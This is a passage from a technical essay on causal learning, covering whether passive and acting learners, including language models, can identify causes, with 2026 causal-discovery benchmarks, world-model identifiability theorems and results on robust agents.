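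At test time, networks that could only watch samples from a new system before choosing did much worse than those that could experiment, though better than those that saw nothing. The network generalised less well when trained on 428 graph structures instead of 1,277, and poorly when trained on 195. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment on only those five, even for combinations it had never encountered.

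Lampinen and colleagues then used a game played from pixels. An object wins a reward if it is unique in colour, shape or texture, but the player isn't told which of the three counts. The player can alter objects with a magic wand and test them. Passive learners mastered this game too, but only when trained to predict verbal explanations as well as actions. Explanations helped even in a set of training episodes that couldn't show which feature counted, because the winning object was always unique in all three. Learners that had predicted explanations about shape later chose by shape, and likewise for texture.

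Finally, they gave a text version of the game to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting the next word. The prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three features ever counted, and the model then played a game in which the third one did. It succeeded if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and failed without them. But when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the answer, the model did far worse on games where texture counted, probably because the examples no longer included tests of texture.

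These learners used data full of interventions to learn a procedure for finding causes. They still had to act to find out whether D affects E in a particular new system.

### The charge of parroting

*Causal parrots* (Willig, Zečević and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models talk about causes without reasoning about them. The sentence "smoking causes cancer" describes a causal fact, but for a model it is a string of words that often occur together. On this view, models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and there is no reason to expect them to generalise beyond it. Judea Pearl similarly argues that a system which only optimises some property of its data, without reference to the world outside, stays on the first rung of his ladder of causation.

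Lampinen and colleagues reply that data about interventions remain interventional even if the learner only reads them. They also suggest that explanations in text could supply the reference to the outside world that Pearl asks for. Their results on held-out links count against the general claim that passive learners can only repeat causal relations from their training data, since a network with that limit would never set D to raise E.

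The evidence about language models themselves is weaker. Chinchilla transferred a strategy from two features to a third, but its training data certainly included text about all three, and text about games may also have helped. Recitation also remains a good explanation for a model's correct answer that smoking causes cancer. Testing whether models can do more than recite requires causal systems that no text describes.

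### Language models as experimenters

Several benchmarks from 2026 generate a hidden causal system at random and let a model experiment on it. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the model studies imaginary crystals and must predict the frequency of one it cannot alter. The benchmark scores the model's predictions separately from its causal graph. With six variables and only observational records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92 per cent of the time, but its causal graph scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means that every arrow is right. When it could also intervene, its prediction accuracy fell to 80 per cent, while its graph score rose to 0.80.

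In a second benchmark, most failures came from designing experiments rather than interpreting them. In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome on a limited budget, and gave the variables meaningless names. Suppose A affects B and B affects the outcome. Changing A will change the outcome, so A looks like a direct cause unless the experimenter holds B fixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers supplied experiments that held the other variables fixed, and in 9 when the supplied experiments let them vary. When it chose its own experiments, it almost never held the other variables fixed. Across all the models, in systems with linear effects, 94 per cent of the errors that the researchers could trace came from the choice of experiments.

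After reading a written five-step procedure, three models that had run no controlled experiments ran between 2.7 and 4.5 per task. They then found all the right causes 87, 73 and 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without the procedure, reached 100 per cent. The instructions were therefore enough to make these models hold other variables fixed, but not always enough to make them find all the right causes.

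*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open-ended task. A production system such as a greenhouse has begun to fail, and the model has 15 experiments to find out why and propose a repair. It can adjust about 25 controls, whose causal roles the benchmark assigns at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses is unreliable. GPT-6 Astra gave both a working repair and a correct explanation in 43 per cent of systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. When a system had two independent causes of failure, no model's repairs succeeded more than 6 per cent of the time. Yet models that happened to try a working repair nearly always recommended it, and the strongest models answered almost perfectly a separate set of simple questions that specified which effect to measure.

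In *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026) found that a classical algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions recovered causal graphs more accurately than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. They present this more as a check on their benchmark than as an evaluation of the models, since random guessing did about as well as GPT-5.4.

The best results show that a system built mainly by predicting text can discover causes it has never read about. It is unclear how much of this ability comes from prediction, because current models also learn by reinforcement, and some of that training lets them act and see what follows. Chinchilla had no such training, so the older and much easier test of it is better evidence about passive learning. The failures show that neither prediction nor reinforcement reliably produces a good experimenter.

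### What choosing adds when the data are equal

If a passive learner and an acting learner hold exactly the same records, the acting learner can't owe any advantage to identifiability. A learner studying the barometer could fall short of the right model for four reasons:

- The log contains no days on which somebody held the needle. This is a limit of identifiability, and more ordinary days won't remove it.
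- The log contains two such days. This is a limit of sample size.
- The log contains hundreds of such days, all in summer, and the learner needs to know about winter. This is a limit of coverage.
- The log contains everything necessary, but the learner's training settles on a wrong model anyway. This is a limit of optimisation.

An acting learner can overcome the first three by collecting better data, but adding the same data to the passive learner's log would work as well. Only in the fourth case could acting help even when both learners have the same data.

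Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can reduce the number a learner needs. Suppose observation has shown that 15 variables form a line and that influence spreads outwards in both directions from one of them, the source, which the learner must find. If it intervenes on the eighth variable and only the variables to the right respond, the source is one of the seven to the left. Intervening on the middle one of these leaves at most three candidates, and a third intervention identifies the source. A learner that must plan every intervention in advance needs seven. Moving the source from the third variable to the fourth changes only the arrow between them, so the plan must include at least one of every two neighbours.

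This advantage disappears if one experiment can change several variables at once. Randomising every second variable, independently of the others, reveals the direction of every arrow in the line in a single experiment. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines proved in 2005 that about log₂N + 1 experiments are enough for any N variables, and in the worst case necessary, if there are no hidden common causes or loops. With eight variables, for example, the experimenter can give each one a different three-digit binary label. The first experiment randomises the variables whose first digit is 1, and the second and third do the same for the other digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so some experiment randomises one of the two variables and not the other. Ordinary observation shows which variables are directly linked, and the experiments then show the direction of each link. The experimenter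 can write down the whole plan beforehand, and someone who only reads the results will learn just as much.

Good records of interventions do not always lead a learner to a good causal model. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a ready-made sequence of informative interventions, its prediction accuracy in four-variable systems rose to 90 per cent, but its causal graphs got worse. The records could have supported better graphs, so the problem was how GPT-5-mini used them.

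Psychologists study this with *yoked* comparisons, in which one subject acts and a second receives the same experience without choosing it. Held and Hein (1963), in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior*, raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in which one kitten walked and its movements carried a second kitten around in a gondola, so both saw much the same things. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight. But the two kittens did not have equal data, because only the walking kitten's experience included steps that it could relate to what it saw.

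Experiments on people can match the data more closely. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults four objects and a machine that switches on when the right ones are on it. In some games any one of the right objects was enough, and in others all of them had to be present. With 16 possible sets of objects and two possible rules, there are 32 hypotheses. Three tests can be enough to settle which is true. If objects 2 and 4 together switch the machine on and neither does alone, the only remaining hypothesis is that the machine needs both.

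In one experiment, 102 people chose their own tests, and another 102 were each paired with one of them and watched that person's tests and results. In the harder games, where the machine needed all the right objects, 69 per cent of those who chose tests identified the objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched. Both people in each pair saw the same evidence and could rule out the same hypotheses, so the difference must come from how they used the evidence. Someone who chooses a test usually has a question in mind and can keep testing until it is answered, whereas an observer may be wondering about something else when the other person stops.

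A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of somebody else's. Only 12 per cent of them found the right objects, below the one in six expected from picking two of the four at random. Proposing tests did not help them when they could not see the results, and it may have made other people's results harder to follow. Samiei and colleagues cite earlier work with similar findings, including Sobel and Kushnir's *The importance of decision making in causal learning from interventions* (2006), in which adults learned less from interventions that others imposed on them.

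Six language models also played the game, choosing their own tests. GPT-5 worked out both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 harder games, a higher rate than the average person's, while the weakest model did so once. Samiei and colleagues did not run a version in which the models only watched, so these results do not show whether choosing the tests helped them.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney made the corresponding comparison for neural networks in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of networks on video games. One network in each pair chose the moves, and both learned from the resulting experience in the same order. The two differed only in their random starting weights, but the passive network usually played far worse.

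Both networks learned from the same experience, so identifiability cannot explain this gap. Coverage and optimisation both contribute. Early in training, each network overestimates the value of some moves. The active network tries the moves it overestimates, gets a poor result and lowers its estimates. The passive network overestimates different moves, which the active one may rarely try, so the passive network's errors persist. Each network therefore needs data on the moves it overestimates, and a network that acts on its own estimates collects those data automatically. Lampinen and colleagues accept that active learning often works better in practice, and expect language models with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies than those trained only on existing text.

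## When an agent's action counts as an intervention

The argument's third premise is that an agent's actions are interventions in the sense the theorems use. If so, an agent's ordinary experience would be as informative as a series of experiments. This describes a toddler exploring a kitchen fairly well but an expert robot repeating one task poorly, largely because the two choose their actions differently.

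### Actions and ideal interventions

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) accept that intentional actions differ from ideal interventions. An ideal intervention is not caused by the variable it targets, changes that variable directly, and affects anything downstream only through it. The paper argues that intentional actions often have these features too, and that they justify causal conclusions when they do. When a toddler presses a doorbell for fun, for example, the state of the button does not make her press it, and the press affects the chime only through the button.

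They also point out that, mathematically, interventions are treated as coming from outside the system, whereas real experimenters choose them using their own causal models. That doesn't necessarily spoil an experiment. The toddler may press the button because she thinks it rings the bell, but her belief doesn't alter the wiring. Problems arise when her choice also depends on the current state of whatever she is acting on.

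A robot's choices usually respond to that state. Suppose a warehouse robot pushes heavier crates harder. In its log, hard pushes will go with slow crates, and a learner that can't see the weights may conclude that pushing hard slows a crate down. Adding the weights to the log would correct this, provided the robot sometimes pushes equally heavy crates with different force. Even if the robot chose its force at random, it would be making a soft intervention on the crate's position, because where the crate ends up still depends on where it started.

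The theorems on latent variables also mostly assume that each intervention has a single target. A robot arm that reaches to dim a lamp also changes its own position, casts a shadow and may knock the lamp sideways. Under Li and colleagues' theorem on blocks, variables that always change together stay in one block. If the camera is on the arm, every movement also changes the view, so the learner has to treat the camera's position as another latent variable.

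Most of the theorems require an intervention on every latent variable the learner must identify. A robot vacuum cleaner can change its own position and the amount of dirt on the floor, but it can't change the sunlight or the temperature outdoors, so it can't use its actions to tell those two apart.

Finally, the learner has to know which records belong to which regime. A robot has a record of the commands it sent, which someone watching a film of it lacks. But if the wheels slip or somebody carries the robot, that record links the resulting motion to the wrong cause. Developers who train models on video often have no record of commands, so they use networks that infer an action from each pair of frames. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) reports that these inferred actions respond to camera shifts and other irrelevant changes as if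 the robot had acted. The paper's correction cut the median response to pairs of frames with no transition between them from 0.527 to 0.043, and made the response to artificial camera shifts between 3.6 and 8.3 times smaller.

### What a controlled world model can identify

A learner doesn't need its actions to be completely independent of the current state, at least when its observations reveal that state. A weaker condition comes from a theorem about *controlled world models*, which predict how an environment will change from inputs that include the agent's action. The theorem, in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), concerns when training such a model recovers both the latent state and the effects of actions.

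Their setting adds actions to the passive one of Klindt and colleagues. The latent variables z that make up the state again follow N(0, I), and the learner again sees only x = g(z). The next state is

z′ = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action and ξ is Gaussian noise that depends on neither a nor z. The matrix A describes how the state evolves by itself, and B describes what the action adds. The agent chooses actions by a *behaviour policy*, a rule that may depend on the state and may involve chance. State and action are jointly Gaussian, and the next state has the same distribution as the present one.

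The learner trains an encoder h, which turns each observation into a representation, and a predictor F, which can be any suitably flexible continuous function. It solves

minimise E‖h(x′) − F(h(x), a)‖², subject to h(x) ~ N(0, I).

Whether this works depends on two margins.

The *representation margin* concerns the part of the next state that the present state and action predict, Az + Ba. Let λ_min and λ_max be the variances of this part in the least and most predictable directions. The margin is

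γ = λ_min − λ_max².

The *transition margin* concerns the variation that remains in the actions once the state is known:

ρ = the smallest variance, in any direction, of a given z.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if γ > 0 and ρ > 0, then every encoder and predictor that reach the lowest possible loss satisfy

h(g(z)) = Qz and F(y, a) = QAQᵀy + QBa

for every representation y and every action a, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The learner has then recovered the state and the average effect of every action, in rotated coordinates.

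The proof uses one margin for each half of the result. For a fixed encoder, the best prediction is the average next representation, given the present one and the action. The constraint fixes the total variance of the representation, so the encoder whose next value is easiest to predict has the lowest loss. As in the passive proof, Zhang and colleagues split h into a linear part and parts of higher degree. At least a share λ_min of the variance in any true direction is predictable, while for parts of degree two or more the share is at most λ_max². For instance, if the easiest direction is 60 per cent predictable, a nonlinear feature can be at most 36 per cent predictable. When the margin is positive, every true direction is more predictable than any nonlinear feature, so the best encoder is linear, and the constraint makes it a rotation.

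With this encoder, the best predictor must equal Q(Az + Ba) wherever there are data. If actions vary in every direction at every state, the Gaussian data cover every combination of state and action, so two continuous functions that agree on the data agree everywhere.

Because of the rotation, the learner still can't separate one latent variable from another. It could if it knew that each motor moved only one variable, because each motor's column of QB would then point along that variable in the representation. That requirement is the single-target condition again, and positive margins do not guarantee it.

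### An agent that acts but cannot learn what its actions do

A case with one latent variable shows what happens when the transition margin is zero. Let

z′ = 0.5z + 0.4a + noise,

with just enough noise to keep the variance of z at 1, and let the agent follow the policy a = 0.5z exactly. Putting the policy into the equation gives z′ = 0.7z + noise, where the noise has variance 0.51. The representation margin is 0.49 − 0.49², or about 0.25, so the learner recovers the state up to its sign. The transition margin is zero, because the state completely determines the action.

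A model with coefficients 0.7 for the state and 0 for the action fits these data perfectly. So does any model in which the first coefficient plus half the second comes to 0.7:

| Coefficient of z | Coefficient of a | Prediction for z = 1 and the usual action, 0.5 | Prediction for z = 1 and a new action, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 0.4 (true) | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

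This agent acts at every step, but its data identify only the state and not the effect of acting. They don't even show whether a larger action raises or lowers the next state. An agent that settled on the middle row might never learn that effect, since it would believe its actions did nothing and have no reason to vary them.

If the policy includes a little random noise, so that a = 0.5z + e, where e is independent with variance 0.01, both margins are positive and only the true model reaches the lowest loss. But the middle model's predictions are off by only 0.4e, which adds 0.4² × 0.01 = 0.0016 to its training loss. This is less than a third of one per cent of the true model's loss, 0.5084. Estimating the action's effect with a standard error of 0.04 would take about 32,000 records.

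If the agent later varies its actions freely, with variance 1 around its usual choice, the same mistake produces an error of 0.4² = 0.16, a hundred times as much. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any excess training loss δ, some predictor has exactly that excess and an error of δ/ρ on freely varied actions. Training may not produce such a predictor, but a low training loss does not rule it out.

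They tested the theory in simulations with two latent variables, two-dimensional actions and four curved mixing maps, using 100,000 recorded steps per run. In one set of runs, the actions were independent of the state, and the predictability of the weaker direction ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 while the stronger one stayed at 0.6. As the weaker direction became more predictable, errors in the state and in the transitions both fell smoothly, with no jump at 0.36, where the margin becomes positive. A positive margin may therefore not be necessary for recovery, though it is enough.

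In another set of experiments, the researchers varied how random each action was while keeping the overall spread of the actions the same. With no randomness, the network made accurate predictions for the policy's own actions but poor ones for others. More randomness reduced the errors on other actions and let the network separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action, although its representation of the state was good throughout. More varied training data also improved planning. When a planner used the network to choose among 210 action sequences of six steps each, it got much closer to its goals as the training data became more varied, and with well-varied data it reached them almost exactly.

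The theorem assumes linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, unlimited data and observations that reveal the whole state. The warehouse robot violates the last assumption if it senses a weight that the camera doesn't show. It could avoid this problem by recording its own random adjustments and comparing outcomes across only those.

### What happens with goal-directed data

The behaviour policy also affects the representation, because it helps determine which features of the next state are predictable. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, Klindt and colleagues trained one set of encoders on images whose joint angles came from a Gaussian random process, and another on images from 10,000 episodes in which a trained agent pursued goals. With random motion, a linear function of the true joint angles explained up to 95 per cent of the variance in the representation. With goal-directed motion, it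 never explained more than 50 per cent, whatever the gap between the paired frames. At the shortest gaps the score was negative, meaning that the function predicted the representation less accurately than simply using its average.

This is evidence about the range of the data more than about intervention. The random data were sampled joint angles, not the results of random motor commands, and the encoders received no actions. The goal-directed data also broke several of the passive theorem's assumptions at once, because the angles were not Gaussian, the joints moved at different speeds, and the angles wrapped round at the joint limits. Speed can't be the whole explanation, because the score was still only about 45 per cent with frames 32 or 64 steps apart, when the two joints' speeds were close enough to satisfy the theorem. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data by exploration that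 resembles a random walk.

Models that do receive the action can learn to ignore it. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if an expert nearly always does the same thing in a given state, a model can predict the next state without using the action. Nam and colleagues tested for this by holding the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. The predictions changed less in states where the expert's behaviour was strongly biased, both in Push-T, a task in which the expert pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in three other environments. They note that a small change in the prediction is not necessarily an error.

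A model trained on Push-T also failed at Avoid-T, which keeps the same block and movements but requires the agent to steer around the block. The ignored actions may not fully explain this failure. When Nam and colleagues gave predictors the true positions instead of images, planning in Avoid-T was at least as good as in Push-T, although the training data came from the same expert. Much of the failure at steering through free space therefore came from the representation. In tasks that required precise contact with an object, the predictors did badly even with the true positions, and their prediction errors often grew by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

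The contrast suggests that an agent need not try every action in every state. How a gripper moves through empty space depends on its position and its command, not on where the block is. A robot that has only approached the block may already have seen every combination that matters for moving away from it. Once the gripper touches the block, the result depends on the shape, position and motion of both, so there are many more combinations to cover. Nam and colleagues prove a simple version of this. If each part of the next state depends on only a few variables, and the model has learned those dependences correctly, the data need to cover only the combinations of those variables.

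The amount of data also matters. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a model of a simulated four-room space. After training on 150 expert trajectories, the model reproduced the expert's most likely move whatever action it received. After training on 300,000 trajectories from the same distribution, it responded to actions almost perfectly. The one-variable example may explain the difference. If the expert's moves vary slightly, the evidence against a model that ignores actions is weak, and a small data set won't reveal it. The network may also have learned what a move does in one place and applied it in others. The paper suggests that even the largest models trained on internet video may still have too little data to learn to respond to actions.

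Adding noise to the expert's actions is an easier remedy. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) retrained the predictive part of a robot model on 100,000 interactions from each of three sources: an expert, the same expert with random noise added to its actions, and an even sweep of the workspace. They then altered actions slightly in a simulator and compared the predicted change in the outcome with the real one. The noise left the ordinary prediction error about the same, but it made the predicted effects of actions about 16 per cent more accurate for pushing a cube and 48 per cent for inserting a peg. The even sweep did worst on both measures, probably because it spread a limited number of interactions too thinly.

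### Varying the policy

An agent can also vary its behaviour by switching between whole policies. Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that practise many *skills* without any outside reward. A skill is a policy with a label, such as one that tends to carry a robot north. In the method they analyse, each label is a vector w of length 1, and every step gets the score

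(h(x′) − h(x)) · w,

which is high when the representation changes in the direction of the label. The encoder learns to pick out the right label from two successive observations, and the agent earns reward for making the score high. The skills therefore become easy to tell apart.

Reizinger and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best encoder satisfies h(x) = Ms, where s is the true state and M is a fixed matrix. The skills must span every direction in which the state can change. Under each skill, the changes must cluster around that skill's label, and across all skills they must point equally often in every direction. Each change must also be attributable to one skill. Their example is a robot mapping a maze with only a camera. It has to move in enough different ways for its images to reveal where it is.

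They also prove that a policy of uniformly random actions fails, whereas Zhang and colleagues' transition margin favors randomness. The results differ because the two learners receive different information. Zhang and colleagues' learner sees each action, so it can learn a lot from random actions. In the skill method, the encoder learns from the labels, which work like the names of regimes. If every skill acts at random, all the regimes are alike and the labels are useless.

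In simulated walking robots, the learned features closely matched the true state up to a linear map. With camera images as input, they still matched the state closely but matched changes in the state only moderately well. A four-legged robot with too few skills visited fewer states and learned a less accurate representation. The assumptions have weaker support. They concern changes in the true state, but Reizinger and colleagues justify two of them with earlier measurements of changes in the learned features, which could be distributed differently. The matrix M may also mix the latent variables, so diverse skills recover the state as a whole but not its separate parts.

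Yiu and colleagues describe a motive that would lead an agent to vary its behaviour usefully. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions and their outcomes reveal about each other. It is high only if the agent does many different things and the outcomes reliably depend on what it does. In their study, both children and adults were sensitive to controllability and variability when they intervened.

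Premise 3 therefore holds for only some agents. Curious agents with varied behaviour come close to meeting the theorems' conditions. An expert that has perfected a single routine may generate data that are little more useful for learning the effects of its actions than a passive record of the states.

### Who decides which intervention an action is

The robot examples assumed that someone could tell which variables an action had changed. Jørgensen and colleagues question this assumption with a dialogue about the Gaussian pair A and B, where observation cannot determine which variable causes the other. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A comes out at exactly 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. When he tries something else and gets the distribution she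 predicted, she declares that she was right.

Sofia's test could not have failed, because she counts an action as setting B only if it leaves A's distribution unchanged, and that is the result she predicts. Someone who believed that B causes A could do the same by accepting only the actions that changed A as that model predicts.

Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule for matching actions with a model's interventions an *interpretation*. Sofia's interpretation is circular, because an action counts as an intervention exactly when it produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention. Under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the ordinary data is also consistent with every experiment, so interventions would never eliminate a model. Premise 1 would then fail along with premise 3.

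It is surprisingly hard to avoid the circle. The following four requirements all look reasonable:

1. If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
2. One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
3. Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
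4. An action that creates dependences which the causal graph rules out does not count as an intervention.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, for actions that change anything, only the circular interpretation meets all four requirements. Suppose an action counts as some intervention d. By requirement 4, its result is compatible with the graph, so the model contains some intervention b, perhaps on many variables at once, that predicts the result exactly. Suppose b is also among the interventions under consideration. By requirement 1, the action counts as b, and by requirement 3, it still counts as d. By requirement 2, b and d must then predict the same result. The action therefore counts as d only because d already predicted its result.

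Escaping the circle requires dropping at least one of the requirements. Dropping only the fourth doesn't help much, because there would still be no experiment that could refute a model with an arrow between every pair of variables. One workable alternative is to drop the first and admit only perfect interventions, so nobody can explain away an awkward result as the effect of a soft intervention. Another is to drop the second, so that any action that sets B to 5 counts as the intervention of setting B to 5, whatever else it does. Omar's failed attempt would then count, and it would refute Sofia's model. The drawback is that a clumsy action can refute a true model, since A might really cause B and Omar might have disturbed both.

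A third alternative counts an action as an intervention only if it is the simplest one that produces the intended change. If a study pays people to smoke for a week and they also take up exercise, it does not measure the effect of smoking, because they could have smoked without taking up exercise, which is simpler. But this rule needs a definition of "simple" that does not depend on the model. Consider a robot that can stand in any of three places on the left or three on the right. The places on the left give rewards of +1, −1 and +1, so a model based on ordinary data predicts that going left gives +1 two times in three. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to pick a place on the left at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the shortest walk and the middle place is nearest, because the robot then always gets −1.

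The same difficulty affects learners that have correctly identified their latent variables. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, A causes B, both have variance 1, and the learner sees only linear mixtures of them. Its data cover ordinary conditions and the first two actions in this table:

| Condition | Mean of A | Mean of B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
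| Action 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Action 3, not in the data | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Action 1 is a perfect intervention on A, and action 2 is a perfect intervention on B. By Squires and colleagues' theorem, the learner can identify both variables and the arrow between them, up to order and scale. The agent then tries action 3, which has exactly the same effect on A as action 1. Under either of the first two alternatives, it counts as the same intervention, so the model predicts a mean of 0.5 for B. The actual mean is 1, because action 3 also changed B's mechanism, which the learner could not have predicted from the training data. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that guaranteeing correct predictions requires assumptions about every action the agent might take, including those it has never tried.

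An agent's actions can even consistently mislead it about the direction of causation. Suppose lamp 1 influences lamp 2, each is on half the time, and they match 60 per cent of the time. The agent can fix either lamp on or off. Fixing lamp 2 also disturbs lamp 1 so that the two still match 60 per cent of the time, and fixing lamp 1 also makes lamp 2 random. If the agent assumes that each action has one target, it will conclude that lamp 2 influences lamp 1, and this backwards model will correctly predict the result of everything the agent can do.

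An agent can avoid Sofia's circle by describing its actions as motor commands, which it knows before it sees any result. A prediction that a certain command will lead to a certain image can prove false however "intervention" is defined. Zhang and colleagues' controlled world model makes predictions of this kind, but they cover only the effects of the agent's own commands. The theorems that separate individual latent variables need a further assumption, such as that a particular command changes only the lamp's brightness. The record of commands does not establish this.

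## What reward and goals push an agent to represent

Even if an agent's actions meet the theorems' conditions, so that its data identify a causal model of its surroundings, the agent may not learn that model. This casts doubt on the argument's fourth premise, that trained systems represent what their data identify. The theorems describe a learner that searches for a model fitting every regime exactly, whereas training by reward strengthens whatever earns more reward. A robot vacuum cleaner might collect enough data to show how the curtains affect a room's temperature, but if its reward depends only on clean floors, it may gain nothing by learning this.

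Premise 4 therefore needs some reason to think that reward favours causal models. Two theorems provide one by showing what an agent must have learned, given what it can do.

### What good decisions reveal

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies an agent that makes a single decision. The agent observes some variables, chooses, and receives a utility that depends on its choice and on the state of the environment. The choice does not affect any other variable that influences the utility. For example, a weather forecaster announces "storm" or "no storm" and scores one point if she is right, but her announcement has no effect on the weather.

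The environment then changes, and the agent is told how. The changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with some function of that value alone. For example, they might fix a temperature, raise it by two degrees, or turn every yes into a no. They can't make one variable depend on another, because choosing such a change would require knowing which variables cause which. A change can also be a mixture that applies one local intervention with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and it can hide some of the agent's observations.

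The agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best possible policy minus that of its own policy. Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent has zero regret under every such change, its decisions determine the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that influence the utility. They assume that no single policy is best in every environment. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions include finely tuned cases in which a variable changes the spread of an outcome but not its average.

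The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision switches. In the earlier barometer example, storms come on 80 per cent of low-pressure days. Suppose the forecaster can't see the barometer and is told only that somebody will set the pressure low with probability q and will otherwise prevent any storm. The chance of a storm is then 0.8q, so the best forecast switches to "storm" when 0.8q = 0.5, or q = 0.625. An observer who knows the scoring rule and sees the forecast switch at that value can calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8, the chance of a storm when the pressure is low.

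| What happens with probability q | What happens otherwise | Forecast switches at | Chance of a storm this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure set low | Storm prevented | q = 0.625 | 0.8 |
| Pressure set high | Storm forced | q = 0.556 | 0.1 |
| No change | Storm forced | q = 0.658 | 0.24 |

The first two rows show that pressure affects storms. If p is the share of low-pressure days, the third row gives 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24, so p = 0.2. The observer has worked this out from storm forecasts alone. In larger systems, the proof works backwards from the utility in the same way, one variable at a time.

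Real forecasters make mistakes. With the mixture in the first row, the wrong forecast loses |1.6q − 1| points on average. A forecaster whose regret is at most 0.05 could therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and the observer's estimate of the 0.8 would lie between 0.76 and 0.84. Halving the regret roughly halves the error, and Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows linearly with regret when regret is small. The observer may miss weak causal links, such as low pressure raising the chance of a storm only from 10 to 12 per cent. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to achieve low regret.

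They tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They reconstructed the causal graph and the joint distribution from the decisions alone, at different levels of regret, and compared the errors with those of random guessing.

### What the theorem does not establish

The "agent" in this theorem could be a predictor. Richens and Everitt's examples include classification and regression, and the forecaster only predicts. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think acting produces better causal models than predicting does. Its result depends on how many changes the learner can handle.

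That range is very large, since it includes local interventions on every variable and all their mixtures. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who must make good decisions, without first experimenting, on a new ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A doctor who could do this for every possible treatment would need to know a great deal about how diseases and symptoms affect one another. Most doctors, and most trained networks, cope with far fewer changes. Richens and Everitt expect such agents to have learned part of the causal model, but the theorem doesn't show which part.

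The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a robust agent. If the data and the learner's assumptions don't determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these changes. For example, a classifier may see many pairs of features and labels and still be unable to tell whether the labels cause the features or the reverse. Richens and Everitt point out that it would need to learn which causes which to adapt to changes in both. Unlabelled examples from the changed environments might be enough for this, since changing the mechanism that generates the labels alters the features only if the labels cause them. Reward can give a learner a reason to use such evidence but can't replace it.

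*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that real agents have to discover changes through their senses, whereas the agent in Richens and Everitt's paper is told about them directly. They have a good answer. An agent that can cope without being told about a change can also cope when told, by ignoring the information. The harder task, coping without being told, therefore requires all the knowledge that the easier one does.

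The post's other objection is more serious for premise 4. The post calls "world model" a misleading term because the theorem shows that an observer can reconstruct a causal model from the agent's decisions, not that the agent uses one internally. An enormous table listing the best decision for every change would also allow this reconstruction. The observer also has to supply the list of variables. An observer who asks about pressure might learn from a forecaster's decisions how pressure affects storms, even if nothing inside the forecaster corresponds to pressure as a separate quantity.

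The restriction to decisions that don't affect the environment excludes most of what robots do. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to decisions that do affect it, including sequences of decisions in partly hidden environments. The algorithm in their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), requires optimal policies and advance knowledge of which variables the decision directly affects. It recovers the mechanisms of all the variables except the directly affected ones. This omission matters here because an acting learner seems best placed to discover the direct effects of its own actions.

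### What long-term goals require

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) addresses the effects of actions directly. It considers an agent given many different goals in a fixed environment, rather than one that must cope with changes to its environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. Its *depth* is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent is competent up to depth n with failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

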